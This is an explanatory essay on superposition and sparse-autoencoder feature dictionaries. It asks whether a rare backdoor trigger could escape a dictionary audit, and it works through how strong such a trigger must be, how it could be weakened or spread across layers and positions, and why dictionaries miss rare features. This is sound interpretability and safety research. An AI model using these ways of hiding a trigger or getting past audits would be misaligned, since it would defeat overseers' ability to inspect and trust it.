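# Could a language model hide rarely active dangerous features in superposition?

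## Superposition, interference and feature dictionaries

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. After each of its layers, the network has a list of numbers, usually thousands long, for every token, called the token's *activation vector* at that layer. Training, rather than an engineer, determines what the numbers mean, and interpretability researchers try to work it out afterwards.

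One of the main interpretability tools is the *feature dictionary*, a long learned list of directions, a few of which add up to approximately any given activation vector. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) described this as the most popular way to break a network into parts without labelled data. If the entries match the concepts the model uses, an auditor can search the list for entries related to deceit or sabotage.

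A dictionary can be incomplete, and a concept that rarely appears in ordinary text is a likely omission. A *backdoor* is behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that appears only in the presence of a particular *trigger*, such as an odd phrase or a date. A feature that detects the trigger would be inactive on nearly all the text an auditor feeds the model, but it would still control the model's behaviour when the trigger appeared. Whether every dictionary could miss such a feature depends first on how networks store features.

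### Features as directions

A *feature* is a property of the input that the network itself represents, for instance that the text is in French or that the sentence mentions a dog. Most work in the field assumes that each feature has its own direction in activation space (the space of all possible activation vectors), and that the network adds up the directions of whatever features are active, each scaled by its strength. With feature values $x_1, x_2, \dots$ and directions $w_1, w_2, \dots$, the activation vector is

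$$h = x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + \dots$$

The features may be very complicated functions of the text, but the step from feature values to $h$ is a plain sum. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a mechanical reason to expect a sum here. A neuron in the next layer first takes a weighted sum of the numbers in $h$, so it can pick out a feature that lies along a direction in a single step. Recovering one feature's value from $h$ in this way is called a *readout*. The simplest readout is the dot product of $h$ with $w_i$, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results.

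The assumption that features are single directions may not hold for every feature. Sharkey and colleagues point out that the field has no satisfactory formal definition of a feature. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that some quantities vary along curves and that some concepts span several dimensions. A dictionary of single directions might handle such features badly even when they are common, so this problem is separate from rarity. The question about rare features is hard to settle even for features that are single directions.

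### Five features in a plane

When all the feature directions are perpendicular, every readout is exact, because the dot product of two perpendicular directions is zero. But a space of $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ perpendicular directions, and language models seem to represent far more features than they have dimensions. The *superposition* hypothesis is that they fit in the extra features by using directions that overlap slightly. This overlap causes *interference*, which means that an active feature alters the readout of every other feature whose direction overlaps with its own.

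The effect can be seen with five features, each represented by an arrow of length 1 from the centre of a regular pentagon to one of its corners. Neighbouring arrows are 72° apart and have a dot product of 0.31, while arrows two corners apart have a dot product of −0.81. In an example from *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), features 1 and 2 are both active with strength 1, so reading feature 1 returns 1.31 instead of 1.

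| Active features | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 | Reading of 4 | Reading of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

A simple repair is to subtract 0.31 from every reading and replace negative results with zero. With feature 1 alone active, this removes the false signals and leaves feature 1 reading 0.69, a shortfall that slightly longer arrows can make up. With features 1 and 2 active, the repair happens to return exactly 1 for both and zero for the rest. With features 1 and 3 active, it fails completely, because both read zero and the only positive reading is for feature 2, which is inactive. Overlap therefore does little harm when features are active one at a time, but a lot when certain pairs are active together.

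Real activation spaces have far more dimensions than a plane. Levine explains that for any fixed limit on the overlap, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with the dimension. A layer with thousands of dimensions can therefore hold many features whose pairwise overlaps are far below 0.31.

### Why rarity makes overlap cheap

Elhage and colleagues built a very small network to find out when training produces superposition. Its input is a list $x$ of $n$ made-up feature values. Each value is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into $m$ dimensions, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then tries to restore it:

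$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

The columns of $W$ are the feature directions, and $W^{T}h$ takes the dot product of $h$ with each of them. The function ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. The offsets $b$ can do the subtracting that the pentagon needed. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to make this quantity as small as possible:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

Here $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$, meaning how much an error on it costs.

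The network had two dimensions for five features of unequal importance, and it stored more of them when they were active less often. When the features were always active, it stored only the two most important, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it stored all five, as arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions.

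Shi and colleagues work through a simple case in which two features share one dimension. Each feature is independently on (1) with probability $p$ and otherwise off (0). The network can give the dimension to feature 1 and always read feature 2 as off. It is then wrong whenever feature 2 is on, so the expected squared error is $p$. Alternatively, it can store feature 1 as $+1$ and feature 2 as $-1$, so that a positive number means feature 1 is on, a negative number means feature 2 is on, and zero means neither is. This fails only when both features are on, because they cancel and both are read as off. That happens with probability $p^2$ and makes both readings wrong, so the expected squared error is $2p^2$.

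Sharing produces less error than dropping a feature whenever $p$ is below one half, and its advantage grows as the features get rarer. At $p = 0.01$, the error is 0.0002 for sharing and 0.01 for dropping a feature. At $p = 10^{-6}$, the error from sharing is 500,000 times smaller. Sharing causes errors when features are active at the same time, and independent rare features are active together much less often than each one is active.

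A network may still drop a rare feature. In another experiment, Elhage and colleagues started from a pentagon of five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, and made one of them rarer than the others. At first the other arrows moved towards it. Once it was rare enough, the pentagon collapsed, with the four common features forming two opposite pairs and the rare one disappearing from the representation. The pentagon arithmetic suggests that this happens because keeping the fifth arrow adds a little error whenever one of its neighbours is active, and reduces error only when the fifth feature is active itself. In the objective, a large enough importance $I_i$ can make up for a low rate of activation. The trigger of a planted backdoor is plausibly such a case, because whoever plants it trains the model on examples where the trigger determines the right output.

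Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to carry over to language models but were much less sure that the geometric shapes would. They also noted that language models know about people with only a modest public presence, including several of the paper's authors. Such people presumably come up in far fewer than one token in a million. This evidence is anecdotal, but it would be odd if networks stored only common things.

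### How a sparse autoencoder builds a dictionary

A network's later layers read features using their own weights, but an auditor has to infer both the feature directions and the feature values from a sample of activation vectors. Levine points out that even compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a sparse signal from few measurements, assumes the directions are already known.

The usual tool for this is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network with two layers. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. The first layer, the encoder, takes an activation vector $h$ and computes a strength $z_i$ for every entry in the dictionary. The second layer, the decoder, multiplies each entry's direction $d_i$ by its strength and adds everything up:

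$$z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot h + c_i), \qquad \hat{h} = a + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

Training sets the encoder weights $e_i$, the directions $d_i$ and the offsets $c_i$ and $a$ so as to minimise an average over many tokens:

$$\text{average of}\;\; \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_i z_i\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The difference $h - \hat{h}$ is the *reconstruction error*, the part of the activation vector that the dictionary fails to reproduce. The first term of the loss is the squared length of this error, so reducing it makes the reconstruction more accurate. The second term penalizes nonzero strengths, so that most of them are exactly zero on any one token, and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the SAE gives up for sparsity. The penalty includes the factor $\lVert d_i \rVert$, the length of the direction, because otherwise the SAE could avoid the penalty by shrinking all the strengths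 and lengthening all the directions, which would leave its output unchanged. Some SAEs enforce sparsity by a direct rule instead, such as the one in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026), which keeps the $k$ largest strengths and sets the rest to zero.

Each entry in the SAE's dictionary is a *latent*, whereas a feature belongs to the language model. Templeton and colleagues, like much of the literature, call both "features", which obscures whether the latents match the model's features, and an auditor needs to know that. A latent may match a feature, blend two features that often occur together, or cover only part of one. A feature may also have no latent. Levine asks whether an SAE finds the features that the network uses or imposes a new coordinate system that merely makes the activations easier to describe. Classical theorems guarantee recovery of the true directions, up to order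 and scale, when the feature values are exactly sparse and occur in varied enough combinations, but features in language models co-occur too much for those theorems to apply.

Even a good match does not show that the model uses the feature. Shi and colleagues distinguish between being able to read a feature's value from $h$, knowing the feature's direction, and proving that the model's behaviour depends on it. A labelled classifier can detect a property without showing that the network uses it, and an SAE can reproduce $h$ well with directions that differ from the network's own. Testing whether the network uses a feature requires an intervention, such as removing the feature and checking whether the output changes.

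With dictionaries of up to 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance of the activation vectors. The reconstruction error's share of the total variance, averaged over many tokens, is called the *unexplained variance*, and here it was up to 35%.

The SAE's loss also has no counterpart to the importance $I_i$ in the toy model. It penalizes an error by its squared length in activation space, regardless of how much the missing part affects what the model does next. Leaving out a feature can therefore barely raise the SAE's loss even when the network relies heavily on that feature. The worry about rare features would be much weaker if the loss reflected their importance to the network.

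### Why auditors wanted a complete list

A single example can show that a model represents deception, but to show that nothing in the model produces a given behaviour, an auditor must examine everything inside it. This is why Elhage and colleagues linked superposition to safety from the start. They wanted grounds for confidence that a model would never deliberately deceive or manipulate, and they thought listing all its features would be a large step towards that. Such a list would also help auditors find dangers that nobody had thought to look for.

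If each neuron in a network carried one feature, an auditor could list the features by listing the neurons. In any network without superposition, an auditor could also find one feature's direction, remove it and search what remains. This method fails under superposition because removing one feature's direction can damage other features. In the pentagon, removing arrow 1's direction flattens the plane to a line and damages the other four features. Superposition also makes it hard to know how many features there are, so an auditor cannot tell from the number of entries in a feature dictionary whether it is complete.

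Elhage and colleagues hoped that a complete list of features would let them show that the features for deceptive behaviour play no part in particular computations, not that a model has no such features. They expected any model that represents the world to represent bad behaviour too, since it has to make sense of text about liars. Templeton and colleagues found latents for deception, power-seeking and backdoors in code, but warned against reading much into their existence, because a model can know about lies without telling them. An auditor would still need every relevant feature on the list, and Templeton and colleagues said that theirs was incomplete.

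An incomplete list does not matter much if the missing entries are harmless oddities. The case for thinking that they could include the dangerous ones has five steps, and the last depends on all of the first four:

1. A network can use a feature that is almost never active.
2. Feature dictionaries miss such features.
3. The reconstruction error does not reveal the omission.
4. Some dangerous behaviour rests on such features.
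5. So a dictionary audit that finds nothing wrong does not rule that behaviour out.

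## When a network can read a feature through interference

The first step of the argument is that a network can use a feature that is almost never active. The obvious obstacle is interference, the false signal that other features active on the same token add to a readout. Because interference comes from those other features, a rare feature need not face more of it than a common one. Whether the readout works depends on how many other features are active and how strong the feature is compared with them.

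### Recovering a sparse list from a short one

Compressed sensing recovers a long list of mostly zeros from a much shorter list. Here the long list is $x$, the values of all $n$ features, and the short list is the activation vector $h = Wx$, which has $m$ entries. The recovery assumes that at most $k$ features are active at once and that the directions in $W$ are known.

Because $m$ is smaller than $n$, many different lists $x$ give the same $h$. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three features, red, green and blue, stored as arrows 120° apart in a plane. The three arrows add to zero, so adding 2/3 of each doesn't change the activation vector. A dark red with values (1/3, 0, 0) therefore has the same vector as a salmon pink with values (1, 2/3, 2/3). If at most two of the colours can be active at once, only the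 dark red can produce that vector.

With many features, trying every possible set of $k$ would take far too long. The standard method looks at all the lists that would produce $h$ and picks the one whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values:

$$\min_{x'} \sum_i |x'_i| \quad \text{subject to} \quad Wx' = h$$

Computers can solve this kind of problem efficiently. The sum is 1/3 for the dark red and 7/3 for the salmon, so the method picks the dark red.

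The method is reliable if $W$ roughly preserves the length of every sparse list, a condition called *restricted isometry*. As *The Dantzig selector*, a paper on statistical estimation, defines it, the constant $\delta_s$ is the smallest number for which

$$(1-\delta_s)\,\lVert c \rVert^2 \;\le\; \lVert Wc \rVert^2 \;\le\; (1+\delta_s)\,\lVert c \rVert^2$$

holds for every list $c$ with at most $s$ nonzero entries. The mathematician Emmanuel Candès proved in *The restricted isometry property and its implications for compressed sensing* (2008) that if $\delta_{2k} < \sqrt{2}-1 \approx 0.41$, the method exactly recovers every list with at most $k$ nonzero entries. The condition involves $2k$ because two such lists can differ in $2k$ places. If $W$ turned their difference into zero, both lists would give the same $h$ and no method could tell them apart. Cai, Wang and Xu, in *New Bounds for Restricted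 Isometry Constants*, proved that $\delta_k < 0.307$ is also enough.

Random directions have this property with high probability, for which Baraniuk, Davenport and colleagues (2008) gave a short argument in *A Simple Proof of the Restricted Isometry Property for Random Matrices*. The number of dimensions only has to satisfy

$$m \;\ge\; C\,k\,\log(n/k)$$

for some constant $C$. With 100 features active out of a million, $k\log(n/k)$ is about 920. With 100 active out of a billion, it is about 1,610, so a thousand times as many features need less than twice the width. Firing rates do not appear in the condition at all. A feature that is active on one token in a billion is recoverable just as exactly as a common one.

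It is unclear whether the feature directions in a trained language model satisfy restricted isometry, because most of them are unknown and computing $\delta_s$ is NP-hard even for a known matrix. The theorem's assumption that $W$ is known fits the network better than it fits the auditor, because the network's readouts and feature directions develop together during training.

### What one layer can read in one step

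A layer takes a dot product, adds an offset and applies a ReLU rather than solving an optimisation problem, so it can lose features that the optimisation would recover. Suppose red is active with strength 1 and green with strength 0.4. The arrows for red and green have a dot product of −0.5, so the reading for green is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, which the ReLU turns into zero. The optimisation returns the correct values of 1, 0.4 and 0 if it considers only non-negative amounts of colour.

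In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) asked how wide a layer must be if one fixed dot product per feature has to return the right value, up to a small error, whichever $k$ features are active. They proved that a width of order $k^2 \log n$ is enough and that a width of order $\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac{n}{k}$ is necessary. The width therefore has to grow almost as fast as $k^2$, whereas for the optimisation it grows roughly in proportion to $k$. Adding an offset and a ReLU does not change this, because they cannot reverse the order of two activation vectors' dot products.

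The square in $k^2$ comes from assuming the worst case. Two random directions in $m$ dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{m}$. If all $k$ active features push a readout the same way, the interference is about $k/\sqrt{m}$, which is small only when $m$ is much larger than $k^2$. Usually, though, some features push it up and others push it down, so they partly cancel. The interference is then about $\sqrt{k/m}$, which is small once $m$ is well above $k$.

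Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved worst-case and typical-case guarantees for the readout $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}Wx + b)$ when every feature is either 0 or 1. They counted a readout as successful if exactly the active features came out positive. The number of active features the readout can handle grows like $\sqrt{m}$ in the worst case and like $m/\log n$ in the typical case, where features are active at random.

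At realistic widths, the typical-case theorem does not yet guarantee success with more active features than the worst-case theorem does. For $m = 4{,}096$ and a much larger number of equally overlapping directions, the worst-case formula allows 32 active features. For a million features and a 1% chance of any mistake, the constants in the typical-case theorem guarantee success only up to an average of about 16 active features. The figure of 16 must be too cautious, since the worst-case guarantee also covers typical inputs. Both theorems also require all $n$ readouts to be right on the same token, while a backdoor needs only one.

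Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, derived a bound that can be applied to one readout at a time. If the feature directions are random and $k$ other features are active with strengths of at most 1, then

$$P\big(|\text{interference}| \ge t\big) \;\le\; 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{m t^2}{2k}\right)$$

The probability that interference exceeds a given size falls off like the tail of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sqrt{k/m}$, where $k$ is the number of active features and $m$ is the width. A width of order $k\log n$ is enough for all $n$ readouts to be accurate at once with high probability.

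### A trigger in 4,096 dimensions

This bound lets us estimate how strong a rare trigger must be. In a hypothetical layer with 4,096 dimensions, 100 features other than the trigger are active on each token, each with strength 1 and a random direction. The interference in the trigger's readout then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100/4096} = 0.156$.

The network needs a threshold above which it treats the trigger as present. The rarer the trigger, the less often the readout can misfire if most firings are to be real. If the trigger occurs on one token in a hundred million and the readout misfires on one in a million, about 99% of firings are false.

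Suppose one false firing per billion tokens is acceptable. A normally distributed value exceeds its mean by six standard deviations about that often, so the threshold must be six standard deviations, or 0.94. Interference can also lower the reading when the trigger is present. To catch about 98% of true triggers, the trigger's strength must be two standard deviations above the threshold, for a total of eight, or 1.25.

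| False firings allowed | Threshold, in standard deviations | Threshold | Strength needed to catch about 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand tokens | 3.1 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| 1 in a million tokens | 4.8 | 0.74 | 1.06 |
| 1 in a billion tokens | 6.0 | 0.94 | 1.25 |
| 1 in a trillion tokens | 7.0 | 1.10 | 1.41 |

A rarer feature therefore needs a slightly stronger trigger. The number of other active features matters more. When 300 are active instead of 100, the strength needed to limit false firings to one per billion tokens rises from 1.25 to about 2.2.

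A reliable rare trigger must therefore be strong in its own direction when it is active. In this example, it must be somewhat stronger than each of the 100 features around it. Its average strength is low only because it is absent from almost every token, and a dictionary's training loss measures averages over many tokens.

The one-in-a-billion figure relies on the far tail of the normal distribution. Vompa tested the normal approximation with 40,000 simulated readouts per setting, but only against failure rates of 0.25% or more. The approximation became more accurate as failures became rarer, though one in a billion is far below any rate tested. The proved bound does not depend on this extrapolation and puts the threshold at 1.02 instead of 0.94, so the estimate changes little without the tail approximation.

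The assumption of random directions is much less reliable, and the real interference could be larger or smaller than it implies. Related features often have similar directions and appear together, as Vompa notes for "Christmas" and "December". Text that nearly matches a trigger would activate features closely related to it, and their interference might all have the same sign. The trigger would then have to be stronger than 1.25 for the network to avoid misfiring on such text.

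A weaker trigger could also be enough if its readout picks up little interference from other features. Garg and colleagues showed that a feature's readout need not point along the feature's own direction, as long as it is nearly perpendicular to the directions of the other features. The trigger needs a strength of about eight standard deviations of the interference in its own readout, and how large this is for rare features in real language models is an empirical question.

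### How a trigger could be weaker

Tolerating mistakes is the easiest way to reduce the strength a trigger needs. If a trigger is allowed to misfire on one token in a thousand and to be missed half the time, it needs a strength of only 0.48. It would also misfire a million times in a billion tokens, and ordinary testing would soon expose it if each misfire visibly changed the output. But a misfire may have no visible effect if the behaviour also depends on other conditions. Dangerous behaviour that arose by accident in training might also be unreliable, and the estimate of 1.25 does not apply to it.

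A network could also combine several weak readings. If it averages $r$ readings whose interference is independent, the standard deviation of the interference falls by a factor of $\sqrt{r}$, and so does the strength the trigger needs in each reading. With four readings, a strength of 0.63 in each is enough. With 16, the trigger needs 0.31 in each, which is two standard deviations of the interference in a single reading. Interference alone exceeds that level on about one token in 44, so an auditor who looked at just one of the readings could not tell the trigger from noise.

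These readings must come from more than one activation vector, so the trigger would have to be spread over different layers or token positions. Combining readings of the same vector $h$ adds nothing, because a weighted sum of dot products with $h$ is just another dot product with $h$, which a single readout could compute. A feature is in *cross-layer superposition* when it shares the dimensions of several layers, so that no single layer holds all of its signal.

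Spreading a feature over layers probably helps less than the square root suggests. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, each layer adds its output to a running total and passes it to the next layer. Neighbouring layers therefore share many active features and much of their interference, and averaging does not remove shared interference. Interference may be more independent across token positions because their text differs, and the model's attention mechanism can gather information from many positions.

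There is little theory on this. Garg and colleagues proved their results for a single layer and left open how several layers might work together. Shi and colleagues warn that bounds on linear reconstruction at one layer do not carry over to several layers without a specified joint representation and width. They also describe *temporal superposition*, in which a recurrent network (one that updates a single state as it reads) must store old and new inputs in the same dimensions. The experiments they describe tested only whether such a network can recall earlier inputs, not whether it can detect a rare pattern spread across them.

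An auditor can still, in principle, detect a trigger spread over several places. If the interference is independent across those places, the squares of the trigger's strengths must add up to the same total as before. Sixteen readings at 0.31 contain as much evidence as one at 1.25, but only an analysis that combines the layers or positions would capture all of it. The network must also combine the pieces somewhere, even if only by adding up many small effects on its output.

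Nonlinear readout is a more serious objection, because it might allow a network to read a trigger however weak it is. The network could first estimate the 100 other features, then subtract their contributions from $h$ and look for the trigger in what was left. If the subtraction were perfect, a trigger of any strength would be readable. This is why the optimisation in compressed sensing can recover features of any strength when there is no noise.

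Vompa argues that language models may use something like a step-by-step recovery algorithm over several layers, based on an earlier proof that transformers can implement such algorithms. If they do, they could hold features in denser superposition than an ordinary sparse autoencoder can read, since its encoder works in a single step.

Vompa also trained several dictionaries on activation vectors from Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight language model, and ran the model on each dictionary's reconstructions. With a single-step encoder, the model's prediction loss rose by 0.100. The loss rose by only 0.041 with a 32-step encoder that found one feature at a time and subtracted it before looking for the next. Another multi-step method did no better than the single-step encoder, and after 16 steps it did worse, raising the loss by 0.132.

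The first comparison suggests that single-step encoders miss information that the model uses. It does not show that the model reads features by repeated subtraction, and Vompa calls the link to how language models work speculative. Subtraction would also use up layers that the model needs for other work, and any errors in estimating the other features would remain as interference.

Some nonlinear processing would make a faint trigger harder to use. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) presents a design for layers that reduce interference by rounding each feature towards 0 or 1. Rounding restores a feature that is near full strength, but it would presumably erase one that is barely above zero. The paper also cites work on GPT-2 small, an early language model, in which small changes to the model's activations hardly affected its output,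 and treats this as weak evidence that the model corrects errors. If larger models do the same, a trigger would need to be strong to survive many layers.

### Computing with rare features

To carry out a backdoor, a network must detect the trigger and combine it with other information. The trigger may itself be a combination, such as a particular name together with a particular date. According to the theory of computing in superposition, a network can compute far fewer combinations of this kind than it can store features.

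The simplest combination is the logical AND of two features, which is 1 if both are active and 0 otherwise. A single neuron can compute it as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, but a network with one neuron per pair would need about $n^2/2$ neurons for $n$ features.

Hänni and colleagues found a design with far fewer neurons. Each neuron receives a random subset of the features and has an offset of −1, so it produces a positive value when at least two features in its subset are active. To read the AND of features 1 and 2, a later layer averages the neurons that receive both. A few of those neurons will respond to other active features, but the average stays close to the right answer when few features are active. The width needed to compute the AND of every pair grows roughly like $\sqrt{n}$, even when the inputs are in superposition.

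They also proved that a wide enough layer with random weights makes the AND of every pair of features readable. A rare combination of two common features may therefore be present in a layer's output before any later layer uses it, and training would only have to teach a later layer to read it.

These results show only what is possible, which may not be practical. They hold for features that are on or off, with only a few active at a time, and they leave out factors that are enormous at realistic sizes. In the version whose inputs are not in superposition, the width grows like $\log^8 n$, which Shi and colleagues put at about $2.5 \times 10^{10}$ for a million features.

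To compute with a feature, a network also needs a clear gap between the feature's active and inactive readings. Hänni and colleagues constructed two features for which a readout could perfectly separate active from inactive, but only by a tiny margin, and proved that no single additional layer could make their AND separable. They estimated that a network of width $m$ can imitate a logical circuit about $m^{1.5}$ wide and very deep if the gap is clear and there are rounding layers between the computing layers.

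A network with $m$ neurons can store exponentially many features, but Adler and Shavit (2024) proved in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that it can compute at most on the order of $m^2/\log m$. They proved this by counting bits. If a network can be set up to compute any list of $N$ ANDs, its parameters must specify which list, and that takes on the order of $N\log N$ bits. A fixed number of layers of width $m$ has on the order of $m^2$ parameters, each holding a limited number of bits, so $N$ cannot be much larger than $m^2/\log m$. For a width of 4,096, the limit is about two million features, ignoring the constant factor.

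The limit applies to networks that must be able to compute any list of the given length. Shi and colleagues point out that a network built for one particular function can be much smaller, so the design for all pairwise ANDs does not contradict the limit. The limit also does not prevent a network from acting on one very rare trigger. By the same count, one more AND takes on the order of $\log N$ bits, which is about 20 when $N$ is a million. A network therefore has ample room to act on a single planted combination, even though it cannot act on every rare combination it could store.

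It is less certain whether training would lead a network to represent a rare feature that nobody planted. Shi and colleagues review experiments in which networks with 50 neurons had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 inputs. An early network seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons, but its advantage disappeared when researchers removed an unintended mixing of the inputs from the task. A network trained on the corrected task with squared error handled half the inputs and ignored the rest. With a loss that penalized large errors more heavily, the network shared its neurons among all 100 inputs, and in one such network each input used five to seven neurons.

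In these small networks, spare capacity was not enough for an input to keep its function, which depended on how much the loss penalised neglecting that input. Training examples with a planted trigger provide that penalty, but a dangerous feature that arises by accident would be kept only if neglecting it were penalised enough on the few occasions when it matters in training.

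## Why a dictionary learns common features first

The second step of the argument is that feature dictionaries miss features that are almost never active. Unlike the network, an auditor has to learn the directions from a sample, and three things can go wrong with a rare feature:

- It never occurs in the sample.
- It occurs, but it affects the training loss so little that the dictionary spends its latents on other features.
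- It occurs only alongside a more common feature, and the dictionary merges the two.

### How often a rare feature occurs in the sample

In a sample of $N$ tokens, a feature with firing rate $p$ is active on $Np$ tokens on average. Samples vary a great deal in size. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, trained dictionaries on 50 million tokens from Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight language model from Google. They compared them with Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs whose larger dictionaries had 8 billion tokens of training. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, used 512 million tokens from Pythia-160M, an even smaller model. The expected number of appearances in samples of these sizes is:

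| Firing rate | 50 million tokens | 512 million tokens | 8 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 50 | 512 | 8,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.5 | 5 | 80 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.05 | 0.5 | 8 |
| 1 in 100 billion | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 0.08 |

If a feature appears independently on each token with probability $p$, the chance that a sample of $N$ tokens contains no appearances is about $e^{-Np}$. At a rate of one in a billion, that is 95% for 50 million tokens, 60% for 512 million and 0.03% for 8 billion. The chance is higher in real text, because an unusual phrase often appears several times in one document and then not again for a long time. If appearances came in clusters of eight, a sample of 8 billion tokens would contain one cluster on average, and the chance that it contained none would be 37%.

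The language model is usually trained on far more text than the dictionary. A feature active on one in a billion tokens would occur 10,000 times in a training set of 10 trillion tokens. Someone who plants a backdoor can also add as many examples of the trigger as training requires, while the auditor's text may contain none. If the feature's direction never appears in the auditor's sample, no method can learn it from that sample.

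A few appearances may not be enough either. Take the hypothetical layer from the previous section, where 100 other features are active with strength 1 and the trigger has a strength of 1.25. Suppose that an auditor somehow knows which tokens contain the trigger and averages their activation vectors. The other features add up to a vector about 10 long on each token. If they vary independently from token to token, this shrinks to $10/\sqrt{n}$ in an average over $n$ tokens. The average then has a cosine of 0.7 with the trigger's direction after about 60 appearances and 0.9 after about 270. (The cosine of two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular.)

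A feature that appears once in a billion tokens takes 270 billion tokens to appear 270 times. An auditor with a good dictionary of the common features could subtract them first and then need far fewer appearances, perhaps only one. But an SAE is trained without labels showing which tokens contain the trigger.

### Competition for latents

Suppose the trigger does occur in the sample. Whether it gets a latent depends on how much that latent would reduce the training loss. For a feature of strength $x$ whose direction is perpendicular to everything else, the best latent strength is $x - \lambda/2$, because the sparsity penalty $\lambda$ pulls it down a little. On each token where the feature is active, the latent then reduces the loss by $(x-\lambda/2)^2$. The average reduction over all tokens is

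$$p\,(x-\lambda/2)^2$$

provided that $x$ is greater than $\lambda/2$. If $\lambda$ is very small, a trigger of strength 1.25 that occurs on one token in a billion reduces the loss by about $1.6 \times 10^{-9}$. A weak feature of strength 0.2 that occurs on one token in ten thousand reduces it by $4 \times 10^{-6}$, or about 2,500 times as much. A dictionary with one latent to spare would do better to spend it on the weak feature.

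With unlimited latents, there would be no such competition. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, derived a test for whether one more latent can improve a dictionary. With the loss written as above, an extra latent can help whenever the reconstruction error is longer than $\lambda/2$ on at least one token in the sample. The test does not depend on firing rate, so a strong trigger that occurs only once would pass.

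However, a very large dictionary of this kind might learn individual activation vectors instead of features. Dorrell shows that with unlimited width, one optimal solution has a separate latent for every activation vector. If a token activates two latents, a single latent pointing in the direction of that token's vector can reproduce it with less total strength and so a smaller penalty. Such a dictionary would have a latent for each trigger token's vector, but none for what the trigger tokens have in common.

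### The recovery principle

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give the most developed theory of what a limited dictionary learns. They assume that every activation vector is exactly a sum of at most $K$ features with non-negative strengths. They also assume the lower half of the restricted isometry condition from the previous section, so different sparse lists of features always produce different activation vectors.

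The first theorem is about *identifiability*, which means whether the sample determines the dictionary. If every combination of $K$ features occurs with sufficiently varied strengths, no other dictionary can reproduce the activation vectors exactly with fewer active latents. A dictionary with fewer entries in total must sometimes use at least $2K$ of them at once. In this ideal case, the true features are the only efficient description of the data.

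No real sample contains every combination. With a million features and 100 active at a time, there are about $10^{442}$. Real dictionaries are also too small to include every feature, and they reproduce the activation vectors only approximately. The second theorem, which Peng and colleagues call the *recovery principle*, deals with this more realistic case. It assumes that:

- exactly $K$ features are active on every input, and the dictionary also uses at most $K$ latents at a time;
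- each feature is active without any given other feature at least some fixed fraction $\rho$ of the time;
- the strengths of the active features spread over the whole range from 0 to 1, without leaving gaps or piling up at one value;
- training gets the average squared error to within a constant factor of the lowest possible for a dictionary of that size.

Number the features from most to least common, and let $p_i$ be the fraction of inputs on which feature $i$ is active. For a dictionary with $m$ latents, the *tail mass* is the sum of the rates of all the features after the $m$ most common:

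$$T(m) = \sum_{j>m} p_j$$

The theorem guarantees that the dictionary has a latent close to feature $i$, both in its direction and in the inputs on which it fires, if

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

where $C$ is a constant that does not depend on the number of latents or features. A feature is sure of a place, in other words, only if it is more common than all the features beyond the first $m$ put together, by a factor of $C$.

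The proof starts by bounding the trained dictionary's error. A dictionary containing the true directions of the $m$ most common features makes errors only when another feature is active, so its average error is at most $K\,T(m)$. The trained dictionary's average error is at most a constant times that. If $p_i$ is much larger than this bound, the trained dictionary must accurately reconstruct most combinations of features that include feature $i$, because otherwise the errors on those inputs alone would exceed the bound.

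Next, the proof shows that if the dictionary reconstructs a combination of $K$ features well at all strengths, some set of $K$ latents must span nearly the same $K$-dimensional space as those features. The dictionary could in principle use different latents for different strengths, but restricted isometry rules that out by keeping the best latents from changing much between nearby activation vectors.

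The last step compares the combinations that include feature $i$. Each other feature is often absent when feature $i$ occurs, so feature $i$ is the only feature these combinations all share. The corresponding sets of latents therefore share exactly one latent, which must point almost in feature $i$'s direction.

The proof's first step fails for a trigger that occurs on one input in a billion, because a dictionary could get every one of those inputs wrong and still have a near-optimal average error. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about such a trigger, though this does not mean that a trained dictionary will miss it.

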